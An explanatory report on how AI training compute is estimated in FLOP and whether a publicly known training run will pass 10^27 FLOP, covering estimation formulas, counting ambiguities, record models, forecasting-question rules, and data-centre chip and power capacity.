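# Will a publicly announced AI training run exceed 10^27 FLOP, and what would that mean for regulation and monitoring?

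## What a training total of 10^27 FLOP measures

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Several laws use this total to determine which models to regulate. As of 2 December 2026, the highest public estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, just below 10^27 (a one followed by 27 zeros). Whether a developer will train a model above 10^27 FLOP, whether the public will learn of it, and whether training compute is a sound basis for rules and monitoring all depend on what goes into the count.

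FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip or data centre performs per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. A single H100 running at that peak would need 10^12 seconds, or nearly 32,000 years, to perform 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that 10^27 FLOP would be enough to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times.

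### The stages of a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

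Few developers publish the details of this sequence, but Microsoft AI does so in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on its first in-house reasoning model. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. In a "mid-training" phase, it trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, weighted towards science, mathematics and code and packed into longer passages. It then used reinforcement learning to produce three specialist models and merged them into one. A training run usually means this whole sequence for one finished model. The total excludes inference, which is running the model for customers afterwards.

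### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers seldom publish the total itself, so outsiders work it out. The standard methods appear in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a research group's database of more than 3,700 models. One counts the operations that the training requires:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, with a token counted again each time the model sees it. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes two operations per parameter, one to multiply by it and one to add the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six.

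Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, the ones that a given token uses. Microsoft's model has 962 billion parameters in total but only 34.7 billion active ones, because each expert layer sends a token to 8 of its 512 experts. Using the total in the formula would overstate the compute almost 28 times. A developer could reach 10^27 FLOP by training a model with one trillion active parameters on about 167 trillion tokens.

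The other method starts from the hardware:

C = n × p × u × t

In this formula, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, t is the training time in seconds, and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation never comes close to 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs.

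Take a run of 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in that time requires a sustained 1.29 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14, so the job needs about 320,000 of them. A chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, with a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15, delivers 10^15 at the same utilisation, and about 130,000 are enough. The answer is sensitive to utilisation:

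| Utilisation | H100s for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | Blackwell-class chips for the same |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 643,000 | 257,000 |
| 30% | 429,000 | 171,000 |
| 40% | 322,000 | 129,000 |
| 50% | 257,000 | 103,000 |

Doubling the time halves every entry. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI training) and probably more. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need about 145 days. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

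### A check against Microsoft's run

Microsoft disclosed enough to apply both formulas to the same training run. Counting operations gives 6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion, or about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, for pretraining.

The hardware calculation takes more work because Microsoft AI does not directly state how long the run lasted. It reports 8,192 GB200 chips (a Blackwell model), 51 hours of overhead and a "goodput" of 90%, meaning the ideal training time was 90% of the actual time. If the 51 hours are the other 10%, the run lasted about 510 hours, of which 459 were productive. Multiplying the productive hours by 8,192 chips gives 3.76 million GPU-hours.

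Microsoft reports utilisation of about 20%, measured against the chip's 16-bit peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The choice of peak matters because a chip's peak speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses to store each number, and this chip runs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Microsoft trained with a mixture of the two, plus some 32-bit work. At 20% of the 16-bit peak, 3.76 million GPU-hours yield 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8% above the operation count. If the 20% had referred to the 8-bit peak, the hardware estimate would have been twice as large, more than double the operation count.

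The remaining gap is unsurprising, because Microsoft rounded its utilisation figure and included attention, the arithmetic by which the model compares tokens with one another, which the factor of 6 leaves out. Epoch AI finds a gap of similar size in the opposite direction for Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP estimated from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from the operations. The total can therefore be estimated reliably for pretraining with published details. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use roughly 150 times as much compute as Microsoft's.

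Utilisation is the least certain input when a training total is estimated from chips and hours. Microsoft's 20% is well below Epoch AI's typical range, partly because the company gave up some speed to make the run exactly reproducible. An outsider who knew the chips and hours but assumed 40% would have estimated twice the true total. Such assumptions are hard to avoid because Epoch AI's database records this kind of utilisation for only 63 of its 3,731 models. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations whenever it can.

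### When the details are missing

Often there isn't enough information to use either formula. Only 38% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a training compute figure, and some of those figures rest on cruder evidence.

As a fallback, an estimator can use the cost of a run, if a developer or a credible source reveals it. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which go into the hardware formula. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, a French model, from the known cost of training and the prices charged by Scaleway, a cloud provider.

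The other fallback is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each of several benchmarks, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. For a model whose compute is undisclosed, it uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, hiding the true values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The worst estimates were much less accurate. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24.

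The benchmark method also overestimates compute as training methods improve, because newer models get more capability from each operation than the older models used to fit the curve. The overestimate is larger for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using extra computation when they answer. Epoch AI therefore does not use benchmark scores to estimate their training compute, which rules out the method for many current frontier models.

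Epoch AI gives each record a label that stands for a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page built on the same database, gives examples. A technical paper disclosing 30,000 H100s for 45 days would support a Confident estimate (about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation). An engineer's remark on a podcast about the number of chips would support a Likely estimate, and a comparison with models of similar ability would support only a Speculative one. Even a Confident estimate is imprecise compared with a fixed threshold, since an estimate of exactly 10^27 FLOP has an interval from 3.3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27.

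### What belongs in the count

Better disclosure would narrow those intervals, but two people with full access to a developer's records could still report different totals for the same model.

Numerical precision is one reason. Arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less precise, and developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then partly to 8-bit formats, with 4-bit as the next step down. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit one as one FLOP each, so a given model's operation count stays the same whatever the format, while the hardware needed changes. A Blackwell chip's peak speed roughly doubles from 16 to 8 bits and doubles again at 4. If a developer could keep utilisation at 40% of those higher peaks, the 130,000 chips worked out above would fall to about 64,000 and then 32,000. In practice utilisation would probably drop, and parts of the calculation need the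 longer formats. Microsoft, for example, kept several sensitive steps at 32 bits. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses 16-bit speeds to convert data-centre capacity into numbers of training runs, so that the comparison with GPT-4 is like for like.

A smaller question is whether to count repeated calculations. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory, then recalculates them when it needs them. Microsoft AI leaves these repeated operations out of its FLOP count, and Epoch AI likewise prefers a measure of utilisation that ignores work with no effect on the finished model. A count of every operation the chips performed would therefore be higher than a figure calculated from the model's specifications.

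Continued pretraining matters more because it can bring a model's total above 10^27 FLOP even if no single run exceeds that. Microsoft's mid-training added about 12% to the tokens, and including it would be uncontroversial. But suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and, a year later, trains it further with another 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute, so it would count 1.1 × 10^27. If the developer described only its latest run, it could truthfully report 3 × 10^26.

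A training total can also omit compute spent on other models. Developers can train on synthetic data, which is text written by an existing model, and the formula 6 × N × D counts the compute used to learn from that text but not to write it. Writing needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. But if the writer has ten times as many active parameters as the learner, writing each token takes 20N FLOP and learning from it takes 6N, so the formula misses most of the compute. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, also raises the question of whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's own training run. Microsoft avoided synthetic text in pretraining and did not distil from other companies' models, but it did distil its three specialists into the final model. The specialists shared a single base model, so adding their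 complete totals would count the same pretraining three times. Legal definitions settle some of these points.

Training totals normally exclude experiments and earlier attempts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* restricts "training compute" to the final run and notes that OpenAI probably spent more in total on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. The excluded compute can be large. Before its final model, Microsoft trained a predecessor with 23 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens. By the operation count, that took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds as much as the pretraining included in the final model's total.

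The two standard methods of estimating training compute can give different totals for reinforcement learning. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and in Microsoft AI's largest job of this kind, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips only generated answers, while the other 768 updated the parameters. Many of the answers never reached those 768 chips, because the system first sampled 16 attempts at each problem and dropped the problem if it proved too easy or too hard, then sampled 128 more and applied a second test. An estimate that counts only the tokens used for learning omits the discarded attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so if one generated token in three is kept, generation takes as much arithmetic as learning, and including it doubles the total for this stage. The hardware formula can instead overstate the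 total. Memory often limits the speed of generation, so the 4,096 chips probably ran far below the utilisation usual in pretraining, and applying a pretraining percentage to all 4,864 would count arithmetic the chips never did. The more of a run's compute goes into reinforcement learning, the more its total depends on the choice of method, and for a model estimated at 9 × 10^26 FLOP that choice alone could determine whether the run is counted as exceeding 10^27.

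## How close the largest known training runs have come

A developer could disclose that a model's training exceeded 10^27 FLOP, or an outside group could estimate that it did. The public might also never find out, because a company can finish a run without revealing its size. A claim that someone has crossed the threshold therefore means little unless it is clear whether it refers to a disclosed total, an outside estimate, or an undisclosed run. As of 2 December 2026, no developer had publicly reported a total above 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI had no estimate that high either, although at least one independent analyst did.

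In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The number came from the launch announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gave no number but judged that each had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. If the public learns of a run above 10^27 FLOP, the figure is more likely to come from an outside estimate than from the developer.

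### A definition precise enough to bet on

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) provides careful rules for deciding such cases. The initiative gathers probability forecasts on policy questions. It opened this one on 17 September 2025 and will close it on 1 June 2027. The answer is "Yes" if a model published by 31 May 2027 was trained with at least 10^27 FLOP, whether the model writes text, makes images or works on biology. US and non-US developers get separate answers, and both can be "Yes".

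The organisers use a developer's own statement of training compute if there is one, and Epoch AI's estimate otherwise. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, they will consult experts and other research groups. They ignore the confidence labels on estimates, so a "Speculative" estimate of 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP would count as a crossing, while a "Confident" estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 does not.

Under these rules, because GPT-6 Astra came out after the question opened, a 6.4% increase in Epoch AI's estimate would change the US answer to "Yes" as of Astra's release in September 2026. The organisers would not score any forecast made after that date. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out before the question opened, so the organisers would void the whole question if new information showed that it had used 10^27 FLOP, twice its current estimate. A model that a company trains but keeps to itself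 never counts, however large it is.

The rules are therefore based on the public record, so they provide a good working definition of a *publicly known* crossing but are a poor guide to whether any training run has actually exceeded 10^27 FLOP.

### The record-holders

Four models mark the climb towards 10^27. The last column converts each step into a yearly rate.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Yearly growth since the row above |
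|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 5.0-fold |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1.2-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | about 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.7-fold |

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from the hardware and the length of the run. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra later reached an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 then became the first model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, exceeding that mark by a wide margin. Epoch AI rated the Grok 3 estimate as high-precision because xAI and Musk had disclosed many details about the chips and the schedule.

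Astra's figure also comes from public remarks about hardware. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and company executives have described the scale of the run in chips. The New York Times included the model in an October 2026 feature on the arithmetic that data centres perform. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relays the feature's numbers, which rest on Epoch AI's estimates: 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and "nearly an octillion" (10^27) for Astra.

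No newer model had a higher compute estimate than Astra in Epoch AI's data by 2 December 2026, when Our World in Data published a chart of it. The database had no higher estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or the later Grok models, though it may have had lower ones or none. The seven models with the highest estimates were all from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, so Anthropic's absence from the top seven is weak evidence about the size of its training runs.

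Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which would put them above the 10^27 threshold. Nesov names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a possible one. The estimate assumes a cluster of 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra chips, running for three months at 40% utilisation and using 8-bit arithmetic throughout. At 16-bit speeds, the same H100s would reach only about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so whether a run crossed the threshold depends on its number format, which outsiders cannot check.

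Nesov and Epoch AI give almost identical estimates of GPT-4's training compute, but their estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, differ by nearly a factor of ten. Nesov thinks it probably used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's mid-2025 table lists 6.4 × 10^25. The gap suggests that public evidence can leave these totals very uncertain, even for a well-known model from a closely watched company. For the RAND question, though, Nesov's figure doesn't count as long as Epoch AI keeps publishing its own.

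### Has growth slowed?

From Grok 4 to Astra, the record for training compute grew more slowly than the long-run trend. Our World in Data estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.7 months. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The record rose 1.9-fold in the 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra, which is about 1.7-fold a year, or a doubling every 15 months. If it had grown 4.3-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, it would have been about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP when Astra appeared, nearly three times the estimate for Astra.

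The comparison is weak evidence that scaling has slowed sharply, mainly because records move in jumps. A growth rate calculated from two models therefore depends heavily on which two are used. The step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 implies growth of 1.2-fold a year, while the step before it implies 5-fold. Anyone using the latest two record-holders in July 2025 would have concluded that growth had almost stopped. The long-run figures come from fitting a line through many models, which smooths out the jumps.

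The estimates are also uncertain. If the figures for Grok 4 and Astra each have a 90% interval of a factor of two either way, and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for yearly growth between them is 0.7-fold (a decline) to 4.0-fold, just below the long-run rate of 4.3-fold. With a factor of three, as for a "Confident" estimate, the interval is 0.4-fold to 6.5-fold, and the long-run rate is well within it. The two figures therefore suggest a slowdown, but moderate errors in both could make growth appear to slow when it hasn't.

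The two models also come from companies with different budgets and release schedules, a problem that looking at OpenAI alone should avoid. After GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, and it did. How much more depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is used. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, the compute of OpenAI's largest run grew 5.5-fold a year using Epoch AI's mid-2025 figure, which is faster than the long-run trend, but 1.3-fold a year using Nesov's.

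The known record excludes large runs that have no compute figure, so apart from errors in the estimates, it can be lower than the true record but not higher. If Nesov is right about Mythos 5, the true record rose about 2.6-fold in roughly the year after Grok 4. That is still below trend, but by much less than the growth in the known record.

A longer period gives a more reliable growth rate. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the record grew about 45-fold in three and a half years, or 3.0-fold a year, and all of the shortfall against trend came after February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published in May 2025, bases its central scenario on growth of 4.6-fold a year in the largest run. In its model, that growth comes from annual increases of about 3-fold in spending on hardware for the largest run, about 1.3-fold in computing power per dollar, and about 13%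 in the length of the run, which multiply to roughly 4.4-fold.

On that basis, Epoch AI expected the first models above 10^27 FLOP in early 2026, about a year after the first ones above 10^26, and more than 100 of them by 2030. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress written in 2025, a fictional leading company has a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025. The publication Transformer pointed out that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier models.

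All of those dates passed without a publicly known run above 10^27 FLOP. The *known* record has clearly grown more slowly than the trend since early 2025. Public data can't show whether the largest actual runs have slowed as much, because so many leading models have no compute figure.

### How firm is the estimate for Astra?

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, but the model's total training compute is still quite uncertain. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the company pretrained the model at its Stargate data centre in Texas and had never used so many chips for pretraining. The number and type of chips provide two of the four inputs to the hardware formula, though the number is only a minimum.

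The length of the run is much less certain. *GPT-6*, a page on the model-tracking site LifeArchitect, dates the start of training to about January 2026 and the end of pretraining to about July. Those dates are a commentator's approximations, and even if they are right, OpenAI may not have used all 100,000 chips for the whole period. The table below shows how much compute 100,000 Blackwell chips would deliver at the 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Values are in units of 10^26 FLOP, so 10 equals 10^27 FLOP.

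| Length of pretraining | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 120 days | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| 180 days | 7.8 | 11.7 | 15.6 |

Three of the nine combinations are above 10^27 FLOP, and all nine use assumptions that an informed outsider could defend. Reinforcement learning and any chips beyond the first 100,000 would add to these totals. Epoch AI's 9.4 × 10^26 is a sensible figure within the range, but it doesn't show that the highest total is four times the lowest.

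A simple calculation shows what such uncertainty does so close to a threshold. Suppose that Astra's estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, with 90% confidence. This interval is an illustration and does not come from Epoch AI. Suppose also that the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true total follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so one standard deviation is

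ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.421

The distance from the estimate up to the line, on the same scale, is

ln(10 / 9.4) ≈ 0.062

The 10^27 FLOP line is therefore only 0.15 standard deviations above the estimate, so on these assumptions there is about a 44% chance that Astra's true total already exceeds it.

The chance hardly changes if the estimate is less precise. It is 46% if the estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, and 48% if it could be off by a factor of ten. Only a much more precise estimate would change it a lot, and if outsiders knew the total to within 10%, it would fall to about 14%. The calculation assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If Epoch AI's method tends to miss part of the work, such as attempts that OpenAI generated during reinforcement learning and then discarded, the true chance is above one half.

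A shortfall of 6% is also smaller than some of the differences between counting rules. If the estimate left out a mid-training phase proportionally as large as Microsoft's, including it would put Astra above 10^27 FLOP. Further training on the same base model would also bring the cumulative total to 10^27 if OpenAI used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP more, roughly three times what it used to train GPT-4. If GPT-6.2 Astra continues from Astra's base model, the total may already have reached 10^27.

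Under the same factor-of-two assumption, there is a 5% chance that Grok 4 exceeded 10^27 FLOP in July 2025. With a factor of three, the chance is 15%. The clause that would void the RAND question therefore has a small chance of applying.

### What forecasters expect by June 2027

Well before Astra existed, participants in the RAND question thought a crossing was likely. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which lists one participant's forecasts beside the consensus, shows that on 17 December 2025 the group gave an 81% chance that a US developer would cross the threshold and a 55% chance that a non-US developer would. By 27 January 2026, the consensus was 86% and 56%. These forecasts predate Astra's release by more than seven months, so they should not be treated as current odds.

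Astra, which many people had expected to pass 10^27 FLOP, fell short on the official estimate, using up one of the few chances for a US model to pass that threshold before the deadline. But the next record-setting model would need to be only slightly larger than Astra to pass it. Even at the slow growth rate between Grok 4 and Astra, a record-setting model released at the end of May 2027 would have used about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. At the long-run rate, it would have used about 2.8 × 10^27. Both figures exceed 10^27, so the dispute over whether growth has slowed barely matters here, though it matters a great deal for when someone reaches 10^28.

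Timing and disclosure matter more. Astra came fourteen months after Grok 4, and another gap that long would put the next record in November 2027, five months too late. A larger model could also come out in time but never receive an estimate, as has happened with many of the newest leading models. On the other hand, PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects 400,000 GPUs to come online for Astra's successor. Even without a new model, a small upward revision to Astra's estimate would cross the threshold. A probability near January's 86% still seems defensible for a US developer, and most of the doubt is now about what Epoch AI will be able to estimate.

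The 56% for a non-US developer is harder to defend. The seven highest estimates are all for models from American companies, and the question excludes any model with a US organisation among its developers. The largest non-US figure in Epoch AI's mid-2025 table was 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus, so reaching 10^27 would require a 28-fold increase. Starting from mid-2025, that would take just over two years at 5-fold annual growth and about two years and three months at 4.3-fold, both past the deadline. Chinese developers have released larger models since the table appeared, and one of them could beat the trend, as xAI did with Grok 3. But a non-US developer would need such a jump, whereas an American developer needs only one more release of ordinary size for the frontier and an estimate of its training compute.

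## The case that chips and power put a larger run within reach now

The hardware available for training has grown much faster than the largest known training run. Between Grok 3 in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record for known training compute roughly doubled, while the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre rose more than fivefold. Those who think a run above 10^27 FLOP is close can therefore cite chips that companies have already switched on.

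### The largest sites

The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which are the combined peak 8-bit speed of all the AI chips at a site divided by the speed of one H100 (1,979 trillion operations per second). The growth rate is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI refitted the trend 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

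The record has changed hands often. Colossus 1 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), held it in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus each led at some point in the next two years, and then Colossus 2, also in Memphis, overtook them in mid-2026. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. That increase over 27 months is also one doubling every seven months, so the trend has held since Epoch AI published it in June.

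The table lists the five largest sites. The last two columns assume 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100-equivalent peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^27 FLOP using every chip | Share of chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 20 | 22% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 28 | 32% |
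| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 35 | 39% |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 38 | 42% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 769,000 | 38 | 42% |

Any of the five sites could complete the run in three months with fewer than half its chips. Even at the 20% utilisation that Microsoft reported for its own model, each would need at most 75 days.

### Two worked examples

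In December 2025 Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest site, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site's monthly output was

23 × 2.1 × 10^25 ≈ 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP

and 10^27 FLOP would have taken about two months. That may be slightly generous. Epoch AI's later data give the site about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the time, and getting 23 runs a month out of them requires about 50% utilisation, the top of the usual range. At 40% the job would have taken 78 days. Either way, a building that existed a year ago could have crossed the line in one season.

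Colossus 2 has four times that capacity. At 40% utilisation, its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents would each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total, and reach 10^27 FLOP in just under 20 days. But SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page that tracks the site's construction. If the three had equal shares, each would still have about 490,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 59 days.

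Abilene is stronger evidence because OpenAI has already trained a near-10^27 FLOP model, Astra, there. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, that is about 100,000 chips, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it pretrained Astra on more than 100,000. The site now has about four times as much computing capacity. If OpenAI repeated Astra's pretraining on all of today's chips, with the same duration, utilisation and number format, the run would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

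### How much electricity it would take

A 90-day run at 40% utilisation needs about 129,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server power of Nvidia's GB200, a common Blackwell model, at 1,833 watts per chip. Networking, storage and other computing equipment add about 14%, for a total of 2,090 watts. The run would therefore need

129,000 × 2,090 W ≈ 270 MW

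of IT power, which is the power for the computing equipment alone. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, that comes to 0.58 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The estimate of the run's energy use needs two corrections, one upward and one downward. Cooling and power conversion raise a facility's peak demand to 1.2–1.4 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. AI data centres draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, but a training run probably keeps its chips busier than that. A fair central estimate for the run is about 0.6 TWh, and a high one is 0.8 TWh. Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026, so the run would use 0.1–0.2% of a year's consumption.

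The total is small, but the run needs the power in one place. For three months, it would draw about a third as much power as San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, and Fairwater Atlanta, the smallest of the five by that measure, has 636 MW.

### Which limits bind at 10^27 FLOP

Grid connections often delay new data centres, but a developer doesn't need a new data centre for this run. Large sites also don't always have to wait for the grid. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, counts about 1,300 MW of generating capacity serving Colossus 2, mostly gas turbines and batteries on or near the site. Only the older Colossus 1 draws power from the grid, at 300 MW. Epoch AI notes that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

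The supply of new chips doesn't prevent a larger run either. A 90-day run needs about 322,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025. Manufacturers have had trouble expanding advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Both limit annual chip output, but *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI scaling*, an index of Epoch AI's research, puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (Google's AI chips) at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

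Hardware failures waste more time as the number of chips grows. Microsoft lost about a tenth of its time to overhead with 8,192 chips, and a run with 129,000 would have almost 16 times as many parts that can break. If the lost time rose from 10% to 30%, a 90-day run would take 116 days, or 29% longer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024) treats failures as an engineering problem that sets no fundamental limit on scale. Astra is better evidence, since OpenAI evidently kept more than 100,000 chips working well enough to finish it.

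A training run has a practical maximum length because chips and training methods keep improving. Beyond that length, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and better methods. Epoch AI estimates the maximum at about 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Even a modest cluster of about 110,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP in 8.6 months at 40% utilisation. Colossus 1 as it stood in September 2024 would have needed nine and a half months, but any of today's large sites could finish within the limit.

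Because one site is enough, a developer can also avoid links between distant sites, which make training harder. Inside the site, chips must exchange results at every step, and the delay on each message sets a minimum time per step. Epoch AI turns this into a limit on model size. It assumes 20 training tokens for each parameter, a standard rule for using compute efficiently, so a model with N parameters needs 20N / B steps, where B is the number of tokens in each batch. Each step includes at least four rounds of messages per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If the model has L layers, each round takes d seconds and the whole run lasts t seconds, then

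N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × L × d)

For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and delays of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Under the same rule, a 10^27 run would train 2.9 trillion parameters on 58 trillion tokens in 14.4 million steps. Over 90 days, each step could take 0.54 seconds, of which unavoidable delays would take up 0.004 seconds. Real frontier models have different shapes from this one, but the differences hardly matter when the time available for each step is more than 100 times the delays.

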